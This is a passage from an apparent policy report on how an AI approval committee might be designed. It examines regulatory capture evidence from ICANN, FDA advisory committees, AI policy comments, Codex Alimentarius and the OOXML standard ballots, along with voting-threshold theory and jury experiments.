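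VeriSign, the company that runs .com, wanted to sell places on a waiting list for domain names whose registrations might lapse. In a random sample of 252 comments from ordinary users of ICANN's forum, 205 opposed the plan and 23 supported it. ICANN's policy council at the time also recommended rejecting it, but the board approved a trial in August 2002 by 11 votes to 2.

In 2000, ICANN chose seven new domain endings from 47 applications. The proposal for .law had 158 comments in favour and one against, but it failed the minimum technical and financial requirements. The winning application for .biz had one supporter and four opponents, while a losing rival had five supporters and three opponents. Counts this small are poor evidence of what internet users wanted, and a few friends of an applicant could easily change them.

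The waiting list looks most like capture, since the board sided with one company against its own policy council and nearly everyone else who commented. But the board said it did not want to deny users a potentially useful service, and registrars that stood to lose business from the plan had urged their supporters to comment. The case may therefore show one business interest prevailing over another, with the public's real preference unknown.

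The study also leaves out the most relevant part of ICANN, the supporting organisations that develop policy, where registries and registrars had formal seats. Palfrey and colleagues suggest that the board relied more on these organisations and on its staff than on comments, but they found no reliable way to assess participation in the organisations. A weak link between comments and decisions therefore shows that commenting is a poor substitute for a seat, but not that the people with seats got their way.

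ICANN's most criticised use of public comments came in 2019, when it renewed the contract for .org, a domain ending popular with non-profits. The new contract removed a 10% limit on how much the Public Interest Registry, the non-profit that runs .org, could raise its fee each year.

ICANN's *Second quarter 2019 Archives by date* (2019) contains 3,326 messages about the proposal. According to an article on CircleID (2020), the Internet Commerce Association, a trade group for domain-name investors, counted 98.1% of the comments as opposed. The association also opposed the proposal, but the trade news site Domain Incite likewise reported that almost all the comments favoured keeping the caps. The total and the near-unanimity therefore both seem sound, although the number of people who commented may differ from the number of messages. CircleID's *What is the purpose of ICANN's comment periods*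 (2019) adds that domain investors drafted some of the comments and non-profits sent many.

The board later defended the decision in a reply quoted in Domain Incite's *Four big developments in the .org pricing scandal*. It said ICANN's values did not require it to accept every demand made in public comments. It also argued that other protections would replace the caps and that the change treated registries equally.

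Removing the price cap clearly benefited a registry, but the comments cannot establish the rest of the case for capture. Customers usually oppose higher prices, whether or not a price cap is good policy. The comments also don't show that the registry worked to get the cap removed. ICANN's staff made the change while renewing a contract, outside the policy council, so the case is also weak evidence about the council's balance of seats. It does show that an overwhelming response to a consultation may change nothing, which matters to civil society groups that are offered comment periods instead of votes.

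A more recent study looked inside the policy council and its member groups. Van Klyton, Arrieta-Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Hegemonic practices in multistakeholder Internet governance*, analysed 5.8 million words of transcripts from ten GNSO groups, covering 2011 to 2020. They looked for three habits of speech that they expected to help dominant groups:

- praising participation without giving participants real authority
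- using technical expertise to keep awkward issues off the agenda
- presenting current arrangements as a proven success.

The DICTION software scored the transcripts by counting words from its built-in dictionaries. The researchers then built a statistical indicator of hegemony, a form of power in which weaker groups consent to arrangements that favour stronger ones. They report that all three habits were present and reinforced the existing distribution of power. Words that express shared values, satisfaction or completeness were associated with higher scores on the indicator.

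The method makes it hard to distinguish domination from ordinary agreement. DICTION counts "thanks" and "welcome" as satisfaction terms, and "everybody" and "always" as levelling terms, so a polite meeting whose members really agreed would also score highly. Van Klyton and colleagues acknowledge that ready-made dictionaries can be inaccurate for specialised discussions. Their results may help explain why weaker groups keep taking part in a process that disappoints them, but a word count cannot show that any policy would have been different.

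### Votes on FDA advisory committees

The FDA's advisory committees resemble an AI approval committee more closely than Codex or ICANN does. They are panels of outside experts who vote on questions about a specific product, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA makes the final decision, but it usually follows their advice. Because members vote individually and disclose financial interests, researchers can check whether people with ties to a company vote differently.

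*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict of interest, but members rarely withdrew because of one. In the 76 meetings that could be used to study votes on particular drugs, some kinds of conflict were only weakly related to voting. Excluding the voters with conflicts would have made the result less favourable to the drug at most of those meetings, but would not have changed the majority at any of them.

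*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covered nearly 1,400 members of drug committees from 1997 to 2011. Members with financial ties only to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour. For those who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds were about five times as high. Members who also had ties to the sponsor's competitors showed no such bias.

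For a member otherwise equally likely to vote either way, these odds mean that a tie to the sponsor alone would raise the chance of a favourable vote from 50% to about 60%, and a seat on the sponsor's advisory board would raise it to about 83%. Two such advisers on a twelve-member committee would add about two-thirds of a favourable vote on average. That could decide a close case but would usually make no difference to a lopsided one, which fits what Lurie and colleagues found.

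The difference between one tie and several has at least two plausible explanations. Someone who earns money from a sponsor and its competitors has less to gain from pleasing any one of them. Companies may also compete to hire the most respected specialists, who may be harder to sway. A rule that treats all industry ties as equally serious would exclude some experts who show no sign of bias, and a count of ties would miss the members with only one, who most deserve attention.

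These studies have the same weakness as the Codex comparison, because companies choose whom to hire. A drug company may invite a doctor onto its advisory board because the doctor already believes in its drug. In that case, the doctor would have voted for the drug without the money. The studies also do not establish which drugs deserved approval, so a favourable vote might have been correct. They are good evidence that some financial ties predict votes and weaker evidence that the ties cause them, but they do not show that companies captured the committees.

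Exclusive ties to one company, the riskier kind, could be more common on AI committees than in medicine. Only a few companies build frontier models, and an expert who advises one of them may have trouble working for its direct rivals. Nobody can measure this until such committees exist and publish their members' interests.

### Industry influence on AI policy

No comparable record of votes exists for AI, so researchers have asked people about influence or studied what companies submit to governments. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy, two years before the government began to examine frontier models under its current scheme. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals.

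Fifteen of the 17 experts interviewed mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. Most of these channels operate before anyone votes, so reserved seats would do little to close them. But the interviews record informed opinion and don't measure how often any channel worked. Agenda-setting may have come up most often just because it is the easiest to notice.

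Some scholars fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this by collecting 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI, then using a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

The results went against that fear. In a comment of typical length, a university or civil society group cited more than nine sources, a trade association or coalition nearly seven, a business about four, and an individual between two and three. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

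Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Many associations speak for those same companies, so the gap between industry and everyone else is smaller than it appears from the figures for businesses alone. A company can send a short letter about its experience and leave the legal argument to its association. The sample excludes comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, so it represents organised groups better than the general public.

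Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" who widen the range of options before a regulator, and businesses as advocates for a particular position. Their data do not support that contrast well. They counted sources without recording which policy each comment favoured, and a campaign group can cite thirty studies that all support the same policy. Some civil society groups also cited their own work heavily. Of the 779 commenters in that part of the analysis, 38 produced more than half of all self-citations, and 13 of those 38 were civil society organisations.

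The researchers also could not test whether any of this affected policy, because many of the proposals have not led to rules. Research on other US regulations is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a 2026 study of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love, which found that agencies made no corresponding change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, which Love attributes to the agencies' wish to protect their rules in court.

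Citations would be an even worse measure of influence on an approval committee, because a developer that controls the test results has little need to cite anything else.

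## How voting thresholds distribute power and error

The voting threshold affects how easily a company can get the decision it wants from a committee, and how often an honest committee approves an unsafe system or refuses a safe one.

### The cost of reaching agreement

*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) treats the choice of a voting rule as a trade-off between the harm a person expects from decisions made against their wishes and the time and effort of reaching a decision. This person will live under the rule but does not yet know who will be on the winning side. The expected harm falls as the threshold rises, and it reaches zero under unanimity because anyone can then block a decision that would hurt them. However, a higher threshold also makes decisions take more time and effort. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

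The time and effort needed to reach a decision rise steeply near unanimity. If a committee needs five votes out of nine and one member demands too much, the others can turn to someone else. If it needs all nine, they can't replace any member's vote, so each member can gain by holding out. If only the effort of deciding mattered, the best rule would be dictatorship, as a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, points out.

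The best voting threshold depends on how much harm unwanted decisions would do, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that on a nine-member committee the expected harm from unwanted decisions is 12 for each vote short of unanimity, and the effort of reaching a decision is the square of the number of votes required. The total is lowest at six votes, where it is 36 + 36 = 72, compared with 73 at five or seven. If the harm rises by a third, to 16 for each missing vote, the total is lowest at eight votes.

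Buchanan and Tullock therefore expect people to want different rules for different decisions. They mention zoning boards, which may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours before they change the permitted use of a plot. In *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues (2017) likewise say that a threshold above half makes sense when a decision would probably hurt the minority more than it helped the majority, and a threshold below half makes sense in the opposite case. By this reasoning, an AI approval committee could require more votes for a frontier model than for software that schedules meetings.

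The theory fits such a committee imperfectly, though, because unanimity protects only people who have a vote. Nine members can unanimously approve a system that harms job applicants if none of them answers to those applicants. Refusals can also do harm, such as when a hospital cannot get a useful diagnostic tool. A high threshold makes this more likely wherever a system stays off the market until the committee approves it.

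### Blocking minorities and voting power

With *n* members and a threshold of *q* votes, the blocking minority is

n − q + 1

because if that many members vote no, at most q − 1 can vote yes. For the twelve-member committee with a threshold of eight, this gives five. If the rules instead require two-thirds of the members present, and only nine attend, six votes are enough to approve and four members can block.

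In a body with n voting members, the number of votes needed to approve a deployment and the number needed to block it always add up to n + 1. Raising the approval threshold by one therefore means that capturing an approval takes one more vote and capturing a refusal takes one fewer. This makes it harder for an applicant to get its own system approved by capturing votes, but easier for a competitor to keep that system off the market.

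A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to their power. The Banzhaf index measures power by counting how many winning combinations of yes votes a member could defeat by switching to no. A member's index is their count divided by the sum of all members' counts.

The users' house of ICANN's policy council is a real example. If each group in it votes as a bloc, the house works like a committee of three members with six, six and one votes. With a threshold of seven votes, any two members can pass a proposal. Each member is essential in the two pairs it belongs to, and no member is essential when all three agree, so all three have the same index.

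| Votes needed, out of 13 | Commercial users (6 votes) | Non-commercial users (6 votes) | Nominee (1 vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 8 to 12 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 13 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With 8% of the votes, the nominee has a third of the power when a decision requires seven votes. If it requires eight, the nominee cannot affect any result, because neither large group can reach eight with only the nominee's support.

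The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is rarely true. If the two large groups nearly always agreed, the nominee would seldom decide the outcome, even with a threshold of seven. Members of a group may also vote differently from one another, and the index ignores influence over drafting. Still, a civil society group offered one of nine seats can't tell how much power the seat would give it until it knows the threshold and which other members are likely to vote together.

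### How often nine members get the facts right

Members can also disagree when they all want the same thing, because they have seen different evidence. Suppose that each of nine members judges correctly with probability 0.7 whether a system is safe. They make their mistakes independently, and they vote sincerely, meaning that each one votes as their own evidence suggests. The probability that the committee approves a system is then

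P(approve) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from q to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*, and *p* is the probability that any one member votes to approve. For a safe system *p* is 0.7, and for an unsafe one it is 0.3.

| Votes needed, out of 9 | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (majority) | 90% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 73% | 2.5% |
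| 7 | 46% | 0.4% |
| 9 (unanimity) | 4% | 0.002% |

Under majority rule the committee is right about 90% of the time, although each member is right only 70% of the time. Raising the threshold lets fewer unsafe systems through, but it soon blocks most safe ones too.

Whether a higher threshold is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe systems are and how much harm they do. Suppose 10 of every 100 applications are for unsafe systems. Moving from five votes to six would stop about 0.7 more unsafe systems per 100 applications and refuse about 15 more safe ones, so it is worthwhile only if approving an unsafe system is at least 21 times as bad as refusing a safe one. Moving from eight votes to nine is worthwhile only if it is about 3,400 times as bad. That ratio seems far too high for software that sorts job applications, but perhaps not for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

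These figures depend heavily on members erring independently, which an AI approval committee would struggle to achieve because its members may all be reading the same developer's test results. Suppose that for 10% of unsafe systems the tests miss the danger and all nine members vote to approve, while for the other 90% members err independently, as before. A majority then approves 19% of unsafe systems. Unanimity approves one in ten, up from about one in 50,000 when all errors were independent, and still refuses 96% of safe systems. No voting threshold can bring the approval rate for unsafe systems below 10%, but tests by an outside laboratory could.

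Unanimity can be a warning sign of capture. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* models a court that someone may have captured. With a small probability, all the judges vote to convict on instruction, whatever the truth. Otherwise they judge independently. A unanimous conviction could come from either kind of court, but a single dissent shows that the court is free. Dewan uses this to explain why the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, acquitted defendants in capital cases if every judge voted to convict. The most junior judges also voted first, so that they could not simply follow their seniors.

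Under the same model, if the nine-member committee is not captured, an eight-to-one vote for approval is 377 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one, and a unanimous vote is about 2,050 times as likely. If there is a 1% chance that all nine members would approve anything, a unanimous vote is only about 5 times as likely for a safe system, which makes it weaker evidence of safety than a six-to-three vote, which is about 13 times as likely. These ratios are the same whether the nine would approve anything because of pressure or because they share data that look good for every system.

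Dewan's model fits cases where a captor dictates every vote. A company that controlled five of nine votes could win under majority rule while the other four members dissented, and Dewan accepts that the Sanhedrin's rule does not address capture through a standing majority. Honest members who talk to each other will also agree more often than members who judge alone. Refusing every AI system with unanimous support would therefore be a bad rule, but when members have all read the same test report, their unanimity adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

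### Strategic voting under unanimity

Members may also have a reason not to vote sincerely. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed this for juries that need a unanimous vote to convict, and the argument also applies to a committee that needs one to approve.

Under unanimity, a member whose own evidence suggests that a system is dangerous affects the result only if the other eight all vote to approve. If those eight are voting sincerely, they have all seen evidence that the system is safe. When safe and unsafe systems are equally common, eight favourable signs and one unfavourable one make the system 377 times as likely to be safe as unsafe. The member should conclude that their own evidence is probably misleading, and vote to approve.

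If everyone reasoned like this, all nine would approve everything and their votes would carry no information. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing strategy, people with evidence against a proposal approve it only some of the time. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe's *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016) calculates how often for nine people who are each right 70% of the time and consider both kinds of error equally bad. Those with evidence against a proposal still vote for it about 77% of the time. At that rate, unanimity approves 52% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, twice as many unsafe systems as a sincere majority would approve. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that enlarging a jury can make it more likely to convict an innocent person.

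The result depends heavily on how much members fear each error. If they think approving an unsafe system is ten times as bad as refusing a safe one, then in the same calculation they vote against their own evidence only 35% of the time. A committee that requires unanimity then approves 0.4% of unsafe systems and 14% of safe ones. A cautious committee would therefore get much of the protection unanimity is supposed to provide, but would still refuse most safe systems.

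Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) replied to Feddersen and Pesendorfer by considering mistrials and communication between jurors. Members who share an aim have no reason to hide what they know, so they can tell each other and then vote for the best decision under any rule. Bouton and colleagues note that this fails when members differ enough in how much they mind each kind of error. An AI developer and a patients' group on the same committee might well differ that much.

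### Voting experiments

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory on juries of three and six people, with either a majority or unanimity required to convict, and with or without deliberation. Under unanimity, a large fraction of jurors voted to convict even when their own evidence pointed to innocence, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the prediction. A model in which people sometimes choose the worse option by mistake could account for both findings. Unanimity plausibly protected innocent defendants because a single vote to acquit, even one cast by mistake, prevents a conviction.

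Bouton and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 864 students at the University of Bonn in 2012. In each of 50 rounds, a computer secretly chose a blue jar or a red jar with equal probability, divided the students into groups of nine, and showed each student one ball from the jar. The students then voted on the jar's colour without talking to each other. Each student earned 100 points if their group was right and 10 if it was wrong. Red stood for the status quo, so choosing blue was like approving a system.

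The experiment compared majority rule and unanimity with a majority rule that included a veto. Under that rule, students could vote for blue, vote for red or veto blue. The group chose blue if it got more votes than red and nobody vetoed it. A student with some doubts could therefore vote against blue without blocking it.

In the first of two sets of jars, 70% of the balls in each jar matched its colour, so a red ball was only weak evidence that the jar was red. In the second set, the blue jar was 99% blue and the red jar was 30% red, so a single red ball was nearly conclusive evidence that the jar was red. The table shows how often groups chose the wrong colour in the last 25 rounds.

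| Rule | Mild warnings | Nearly conclusive warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority with a veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |

With mild warnings, groups under unanimity were wrong 38.3% of the time, about three times as often as under either of the other rules. That is not much better than always choosing red, which would have been wrong half the time. Students who saw a red ball blocked the decision 47% of the time, about twice as often as the theory predicted. As a result, almost all the mistakes were wrongful refusals. Bouton and colleagues simulated group decisions from the students' votes and found that when five of the nine balls were blue, which made blue the right choice, groups would choose it only 4% of the time.

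In both experiments, people voted against their own evidence under unanimity, but too rarely to cause the wrongful approvals (or convictions) that Feddersen and Pesendorfer warned of. Unanimity protected against those errors, but in Bonn it also led to many wrongful refusals. The 38.3% figure counts both errors equally, so a committee that worried mainly about unsafe approvals might find unanimity more acceptable than the figure suggests.

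Majority rule did badly in the second setting because students who had seen nothing unusual could outvote those with nearly conclusive evidence. The veto rule let students with such evidence stop the decision. The small difference between the veto rule and unanimity in this setting was not statistically significant. The problem with majority rule could easily arise on an AI committee. If one member's testers get a model to produce working instructions for a weapon and the other eight members' testers find nothing, the committee should probably refuse deployment, even if those eight vote to approve it.

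In their theoretical article *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018) argue that majority rule with a veto is better for everyone than the unanimity rules in common use. Their comparison also holds if some members oppose a proposal for private reasons, since those members would block it under either rule. This is a good argument for adding an ordinary no vote to any committee whose members already have vetoes, but not for giving vetoes to a committee that decides by majority, because a competitor of the applicant could then block a safe system alone.

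Committee members can normally talk before voting, unlike the students in Bonn. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity with and without discussion. Without discussion, the three rules produced significantly different results, much as theory predicted. Discussion greatly reduced these differences and improved the groups' decisions under every rule.

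If that holds for AI committees, the choice of threshold matters less than whether members share their evidence. But discussion takes little time or effort in a laboratory. A committee with a deadline and a long queue of applications might stop discussing a system as soon as it had enough votes, which would make the threshold matter more.

### Members with opposed interests

Students in laboratory groups usually know exactly how reliable their evidence is, whereas nobody could tell a committee member that their judgement is right 70% of the time. This difference may not matter much, since the subjects in Li and Suzuki's *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* (2015) still voted strategically when they weren't told the probabilities. Feedback is probably a bigger difference. The students in Bonn learned the colour of the jar after every round, but a committee that refuses a system may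 never find out whether it was safe.

The most important difference is that the students in Bonn all wanted the right answer. Someone who works for the applicant gains from an approval even if the system is unsafe, so their vote is little evidence of safety. Suppose two of the nine members always vote to approve and the other seven vote sincerely, with the same 70% accuracy. A majority then requires only three of the seven sincere votes, and the committee approves 35% of unsafe systems instead of 9.9%. Raising the threshold to seven of the nine votes reduces this to 2.9%, and the committee still approves 65% of safe systems.

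If the two biased members instead work for competitors and always vote to refuse, a threshold of seven requires every sincere member to agree, and the committee approves only 8% of safe systems. A high threshold therefore corrects for members who favour approval but worsens the effect of members who favour refusal. The same member could have both biases, voting for their employer's systems and against its competitors'.

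Goeree and Yariv's experiment comes closest to these conditions because it varied whether members' interests were common or conflicting. Discussion improved decisions in both cases, which is some evidence that members with opposed interests can still learn from each other. But a developer's employee on an AI committee may know about test results that nobody else can check, and their career may depend on the outcome. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how independent experts would behave on such a committee than to how the applicant's allies would.

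## Close votes in Codex and packed votes in standards bodies

Codex and the standards bodies prefer consensus and vote mainly when members have argued for years and neither side will give way. Their contested votes therefore involve the kind of opposed interests that voting experiments mostly leave out.

### How Codex votes

Specialist committees draft Codex standards, and the full Codex Alimentarius Commission adopts them. According to its *Information for delegates*, the Commission votes on a standard only if efforts to reach consensus have failed. A simple majority of the votes cast then decides, and abstentions do not count. A draft goes through up to eight steps, with interim adoption at step 5 and final adoption at step 8. In a letter to members, *Conduct of discussions at CAC45* (2022), the Commission's chair, Steve Wearne, explained that members who want to skip steps during a session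 may need two-thirds of the votes.

The closest votes have been about drugs that make farm animals grow faster or leaner. Codex sets maximum residue limits, the highest amounts of these drugs that may remain in meat. The United States and its allies wanted limits, which would make it harder for importing countries to refuse their meat. The European Union bans growth promoters and did not want an international standard that implied they were acceptable.

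| Final vote on residue limits | For | Against | Abstentions | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth hormones, 1995 | 33 | 29 | 7 | 53.2% |
| Ractopamine, 2012 | 69 | 67 | 7 | 50.7% |
| Zilpaterol, 2023 | 88 | 49 | 11 | 64.2% |

All three passed, but none would have passed if Codex required two-thirds. Zilpaterol would have fallen four votes short.

### Growth hormones, 1995

In 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission had limits for five growth hormones ready for final adoption. Spain, speaking for the EU's members, asked for a delay until after a planned European Community conference on the subject. The motion failed 31 to 28. The United States then requested a secret ballot, a majority agreed, and the limits passed 33 to 29, according to the Commission's report of the session. If two supporters had changed sides, the vote would have been tied.

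At the same session, Spain asked for a delay on bovine somatotropin (rBST), a hormone that makes cows produce more milk. This time the motion passed, by 33 votes to 31. Hungary, Iran, Lebanon and South Korea had opposed the first delay but supported the second, while Iraq, Kenya and the United Kingdom did the reverse. Seven countries that had not taken part in the first vote took part in the second. With margins this small, attendance could have decided either result.

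The European Community's observer said that the secret ballot contradicted the Commission's promise of more transparency, and warned that the Community might rethink its participation. Several EU governments immediately distanced themselves from the warning. Consumers International, an observer group, complained that the session had improved neither transparency nor consumers' confidence in Codex. The Community, which had already made a preliminary request for membership, stayed and became a member in 2003.

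The EU did not apply the limits either. A British minister told Parliament that October that they were not binding and that the Community had banned hormonal growth promoters since 1988 (Hansard, 1995). The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization, which ruled against the EU in 1998 because it had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. The EU kept the ban anyway. The losers of the Codex vote could therefore ignore the standard, but the wider dispute led to extra American and Canadian tariffs on EU exports from 1999.

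### Ractopamine, 2012

Limits on ractopamine, a drug that keeps pigs lean, reached the final step of the Codex procedure in 2010, but the Commission could not agree on them. In 2012 Ghana asked for a vote, and this time the EU requested the secret ballot. Members voted 92 to 41 to hold the vote in secret, 68 to 64 to proceed to a vote on adoption, and 69 to 67 to adopt the limits, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). If one supporter had changed sides, the final vote would have been tied. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* reports seven abstentions.

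The EU and eight other countries recorded reservations. In October EU ministers concluded that adopting standards by a slim majority "undermines the credibility and universal acceptance of the standards", according to the text reposted by the pig-farming website 3tres3 (2012). They kept the ban on ractopamine and on meat from animals treated with it, citing scientific uncertainty and animal welfare.

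An earlier draft, the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), listed possible changes to Codex's rules. Codex could drop work early when consensus looked impossible, or suspend a draft at the last step until members agreed. Some governments also wanted to require transparency and a large majority for any vote. The call for transparency is hard to reconcile with the EU's request for a secret ballot three months earlier.

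China and Russia also kept their bans, and in at least one large market the importer's rules influenced producers more than the standard did. In 2019 two big American meat companies, JBS USA and Tyson Foods, moved to stop their pork suppliers from using ractopamine so that they could sell to China.

### Zilpaterol, 2022 and 2023

In 2012 the EU and others opposed even asking the joint FAO/WHO expert committee to assess the safety of zilpaterol, a growth promoter for cattle. They argued that the EU would block consensus on any limits, so the assessment would waste time and money. The Codex Commission put the drug on the list for evaluation anyway, after the FAO's legal counsel advised that Codex needed predictable procedures.

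The limits won interim adoption in November 2022, with 87 votes in favour. Supporters then sought final adoption at the same session, which required a change of procedure and so a two-thirds majority. They got 84 votes and needed 87, according to Agri-Pulse's *US gets partial victory in vet drug battle with EU, China*. If 87 was two-thirds of the total, there were at most 46 votes against. The EU cast 27 of them, well over half, on behalf of its member countries. The United Kingdom, South Korea and Qatar abstained.

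Over the next year, Wearne consulted nearly 90 members in search of a compromise. At the 2023 session, the United Kingdom proposed a footnote saying that meat produced with zilpaterol should be traded only if the countries concerned agreed. China supported it, but other members feared that it would create "second class standards", and the proposal failed. The Commission voted by 86 to 51 to move the limits to the final step, then by 88 to 49 to adopt them, with 11 abstentions each time, according to the food standards specialist Christophe Leprêtre (2024).

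Almost every delegation accepted the experts' risk assessment, but members disagreed about whether Codex should also consider matters such as animal welfare and consumers' dislike of growth promoters. In laboratory voting experiments, groups decide better after they share their evidence, but sharing evidence could not have settled this disagreement, which was about Codex's purpose.

After the vote, the EU said it would not accept meat from treated animals, and the United Kingdom pointed out that its law prohibited the drug. Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023) reported that China called the vote "the second time we witnessed the failure of Codex" and said it undermined the principle of consensus. Russia also voted against the limits and regretted the lack of consensus.

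Codex appears to have held no further contested votes on standards in 2025 or 2026. Countries that disagreed with a text recorded reservations instead, according to Leprêtre (2025) for the 2025 session and Keller and Heckman's *Codex Alimentarius main outcome 49th meeting Codex Alimentarius Commission CAC49* for the 2026 session.

### The case for voting

The drug industry's international federation, IFAH, welcomed the ractopamine vote as the end of a deadlock in *Codex Alimentarius Breaks Deadlock on Veterinary Medicines* (2012). The federation had an interest in the result, but the history of rBST supports its point. After the 1995 delay, the rBST limits stayed at the final step. Members debated them at length again in 2015 without adopting them, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015). For twenty years, countries that wanted an international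 limit had none, even though the experts had reviewed the hormone three times.

A limit can also be useful to countries that have not taken sides. Some developing countries told the 2023 session that they did not allow zilpaterol themselves but wanted a Codex limit so that they could check imported meat. Other such countries said that a limit might let them permit the drug later. Opponents could "abstain from acceptance", in the words of Codex's procedural manual. On this view, the EU was trying to stop other countries from having a standard that the EU was free to ignore.

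The EU could reply that the standard can harm countries that reject it, because it carries weight in trade disputes. The dispute over hormones shows that this worry was reasonable.

It is harder to say how much the votes damaged trust in Codex. The complaints came from the losing side, usually within days or months of the vote, and both sides complain when they lose. When the Codex Alimentarius Commission adopted a set of guidelines by 46 votes to 16, the United States called it "highly inappropriate" to do so before countries had considered the legal consequences, according to a Commission report. But the United States also said, after winning a vote in 2012, that voting should be a rare exception, which is better evidence that both sides shared the worry.

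Members have kept attending Codex sessions. Delegations came from 144 countries in 2012 and from 158 in 2023, although people could attend the later session remotely. Apart from the limits for zilpaterol, the 2023 session adopted every standard before it without sending any back to a committee. Codex seems able to survive an occasional close vote, perhaps because a country that loses can keep its own law. Members of an AI approval committee would not have this option. If the committee approved a system by 69 votes to 67, the members who lost could not keep the system off the market for the people they represent.

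### Attempts to change Codex's rules

At its 1995 session, the Commission asked two sets of committees to study how to reach consensus more easily. In 1999 it added the rule that it should vote only after efforts at consensus have failed. Members also discussed raising the voting threshold to two-thirds but could not agree.

According to FAO's record of the debate, several delegations suggested a compromise under which a text would need a two-thirds majority at the first two sessions that considered it for adoption, and a simple majority after that. Opponents could then have delayed a text with narrow support but not blocked it permanently. The ractopamine limits came up for final adoption in 2010, so they could still have passed by 69 to 67 at their third session.

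Little evidence suggests that the 1999 rule made agreement easier. Few standards have needed a vote, perhaps because the rule discouraged voting, but most food standards also divide countries less than growth promoters do. The rule also does not specify who decides that efforts at consensus have failed. In 2012 members settled that question with another vote, which those who wanted a decision won by four votes.

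### The ballots on Microsoft's document format

Countries and companies can often gain a vote in a standards body by joining a committee, whereas nobody can create a new member country to win a vote at Codex. The ballots on Office Open XML (OOXML), the format behind Microsoft's .docx files, showed how much this matters when a decision is worth a lot of money.

Governments had begun to ask for office software that used open standards. ISO and IEC had already approved OOXML's rival, the OpenDocument Format (ODF), which IBM and Sun Microsystems supported. Microsoft took OOXML to Ecma International, an industry standards association, which adopted it in December 2006 and sent it to ISO and IEC for fast-track approval. National standards bodies had five months to review about 6,000 pages.

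Approval required at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members (the countries that commit to working on the joint committee) to be positive, and no more than a quarter of the votes from all national bodies to be negative. Abstentions did not count in either calculation.

In the months before the ballot closed, the number of participating members rose from 30 to 41. The newcomers included Cyprus, Jamaica, Lebanon and Malta, and most of them voted for OOXML. Microsoft and IBM both lobbied hard, but joining late does not prove that anyone recruited the new members, since a country may take an interest in a committee only when it has an important decision to make.

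Companies also joined national committees. In Sweden, more than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, paid a fee to join just in time to vote on August 27, 2007. The committee voted 25 to 6 in favour. A Microsoft employee had written to partners offering marketing support if they joined and voted yes. Microsoft admitted this, called it a mistake by one person, and said it had told the partners to disregard the offer. Sweden's standards institute annulled the vote, but its stated reason was that one participant had voted more than once. It had no time to hold another vote, so Sweden abstained.

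The international ballot closed on September 2 and failed on both counts:

| | Required | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes votes among participating members | At least 66.7% | 53% (17 of 32) | 75% (24 of 32) |
| No votes among all national bodies | At most 25% | 26% (18 of 69) | 14% (10 of 71) |

OOXML missed the first test by five votes and the second by one. There were too few late joiners for it to pass.

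National bodies had sent thousands of comments, about a thousand of them distinct. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to deal with them, and settled most in a single paper ballot without discussing them one by one. Countries then had a month to change their votes. The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Denmark and Norway switched from no to yes, and OOXML passed.

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. The appeals did not win enough support on the technical boards of ISO and IEC to go further, and the two bodies published the standard in November 2008.

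Whether Microsoft captured the process is less clear than the Swedish episode suggests. The countries that changed the result had been members all along, and some may have switched because the revised text answered their objections. Microsoft's main opponents also had a product to protect. Norway's vote is more troubling. Its standards body voted yes although most of its technical committee was opposed, and thirteen committee members resigned that autumn.

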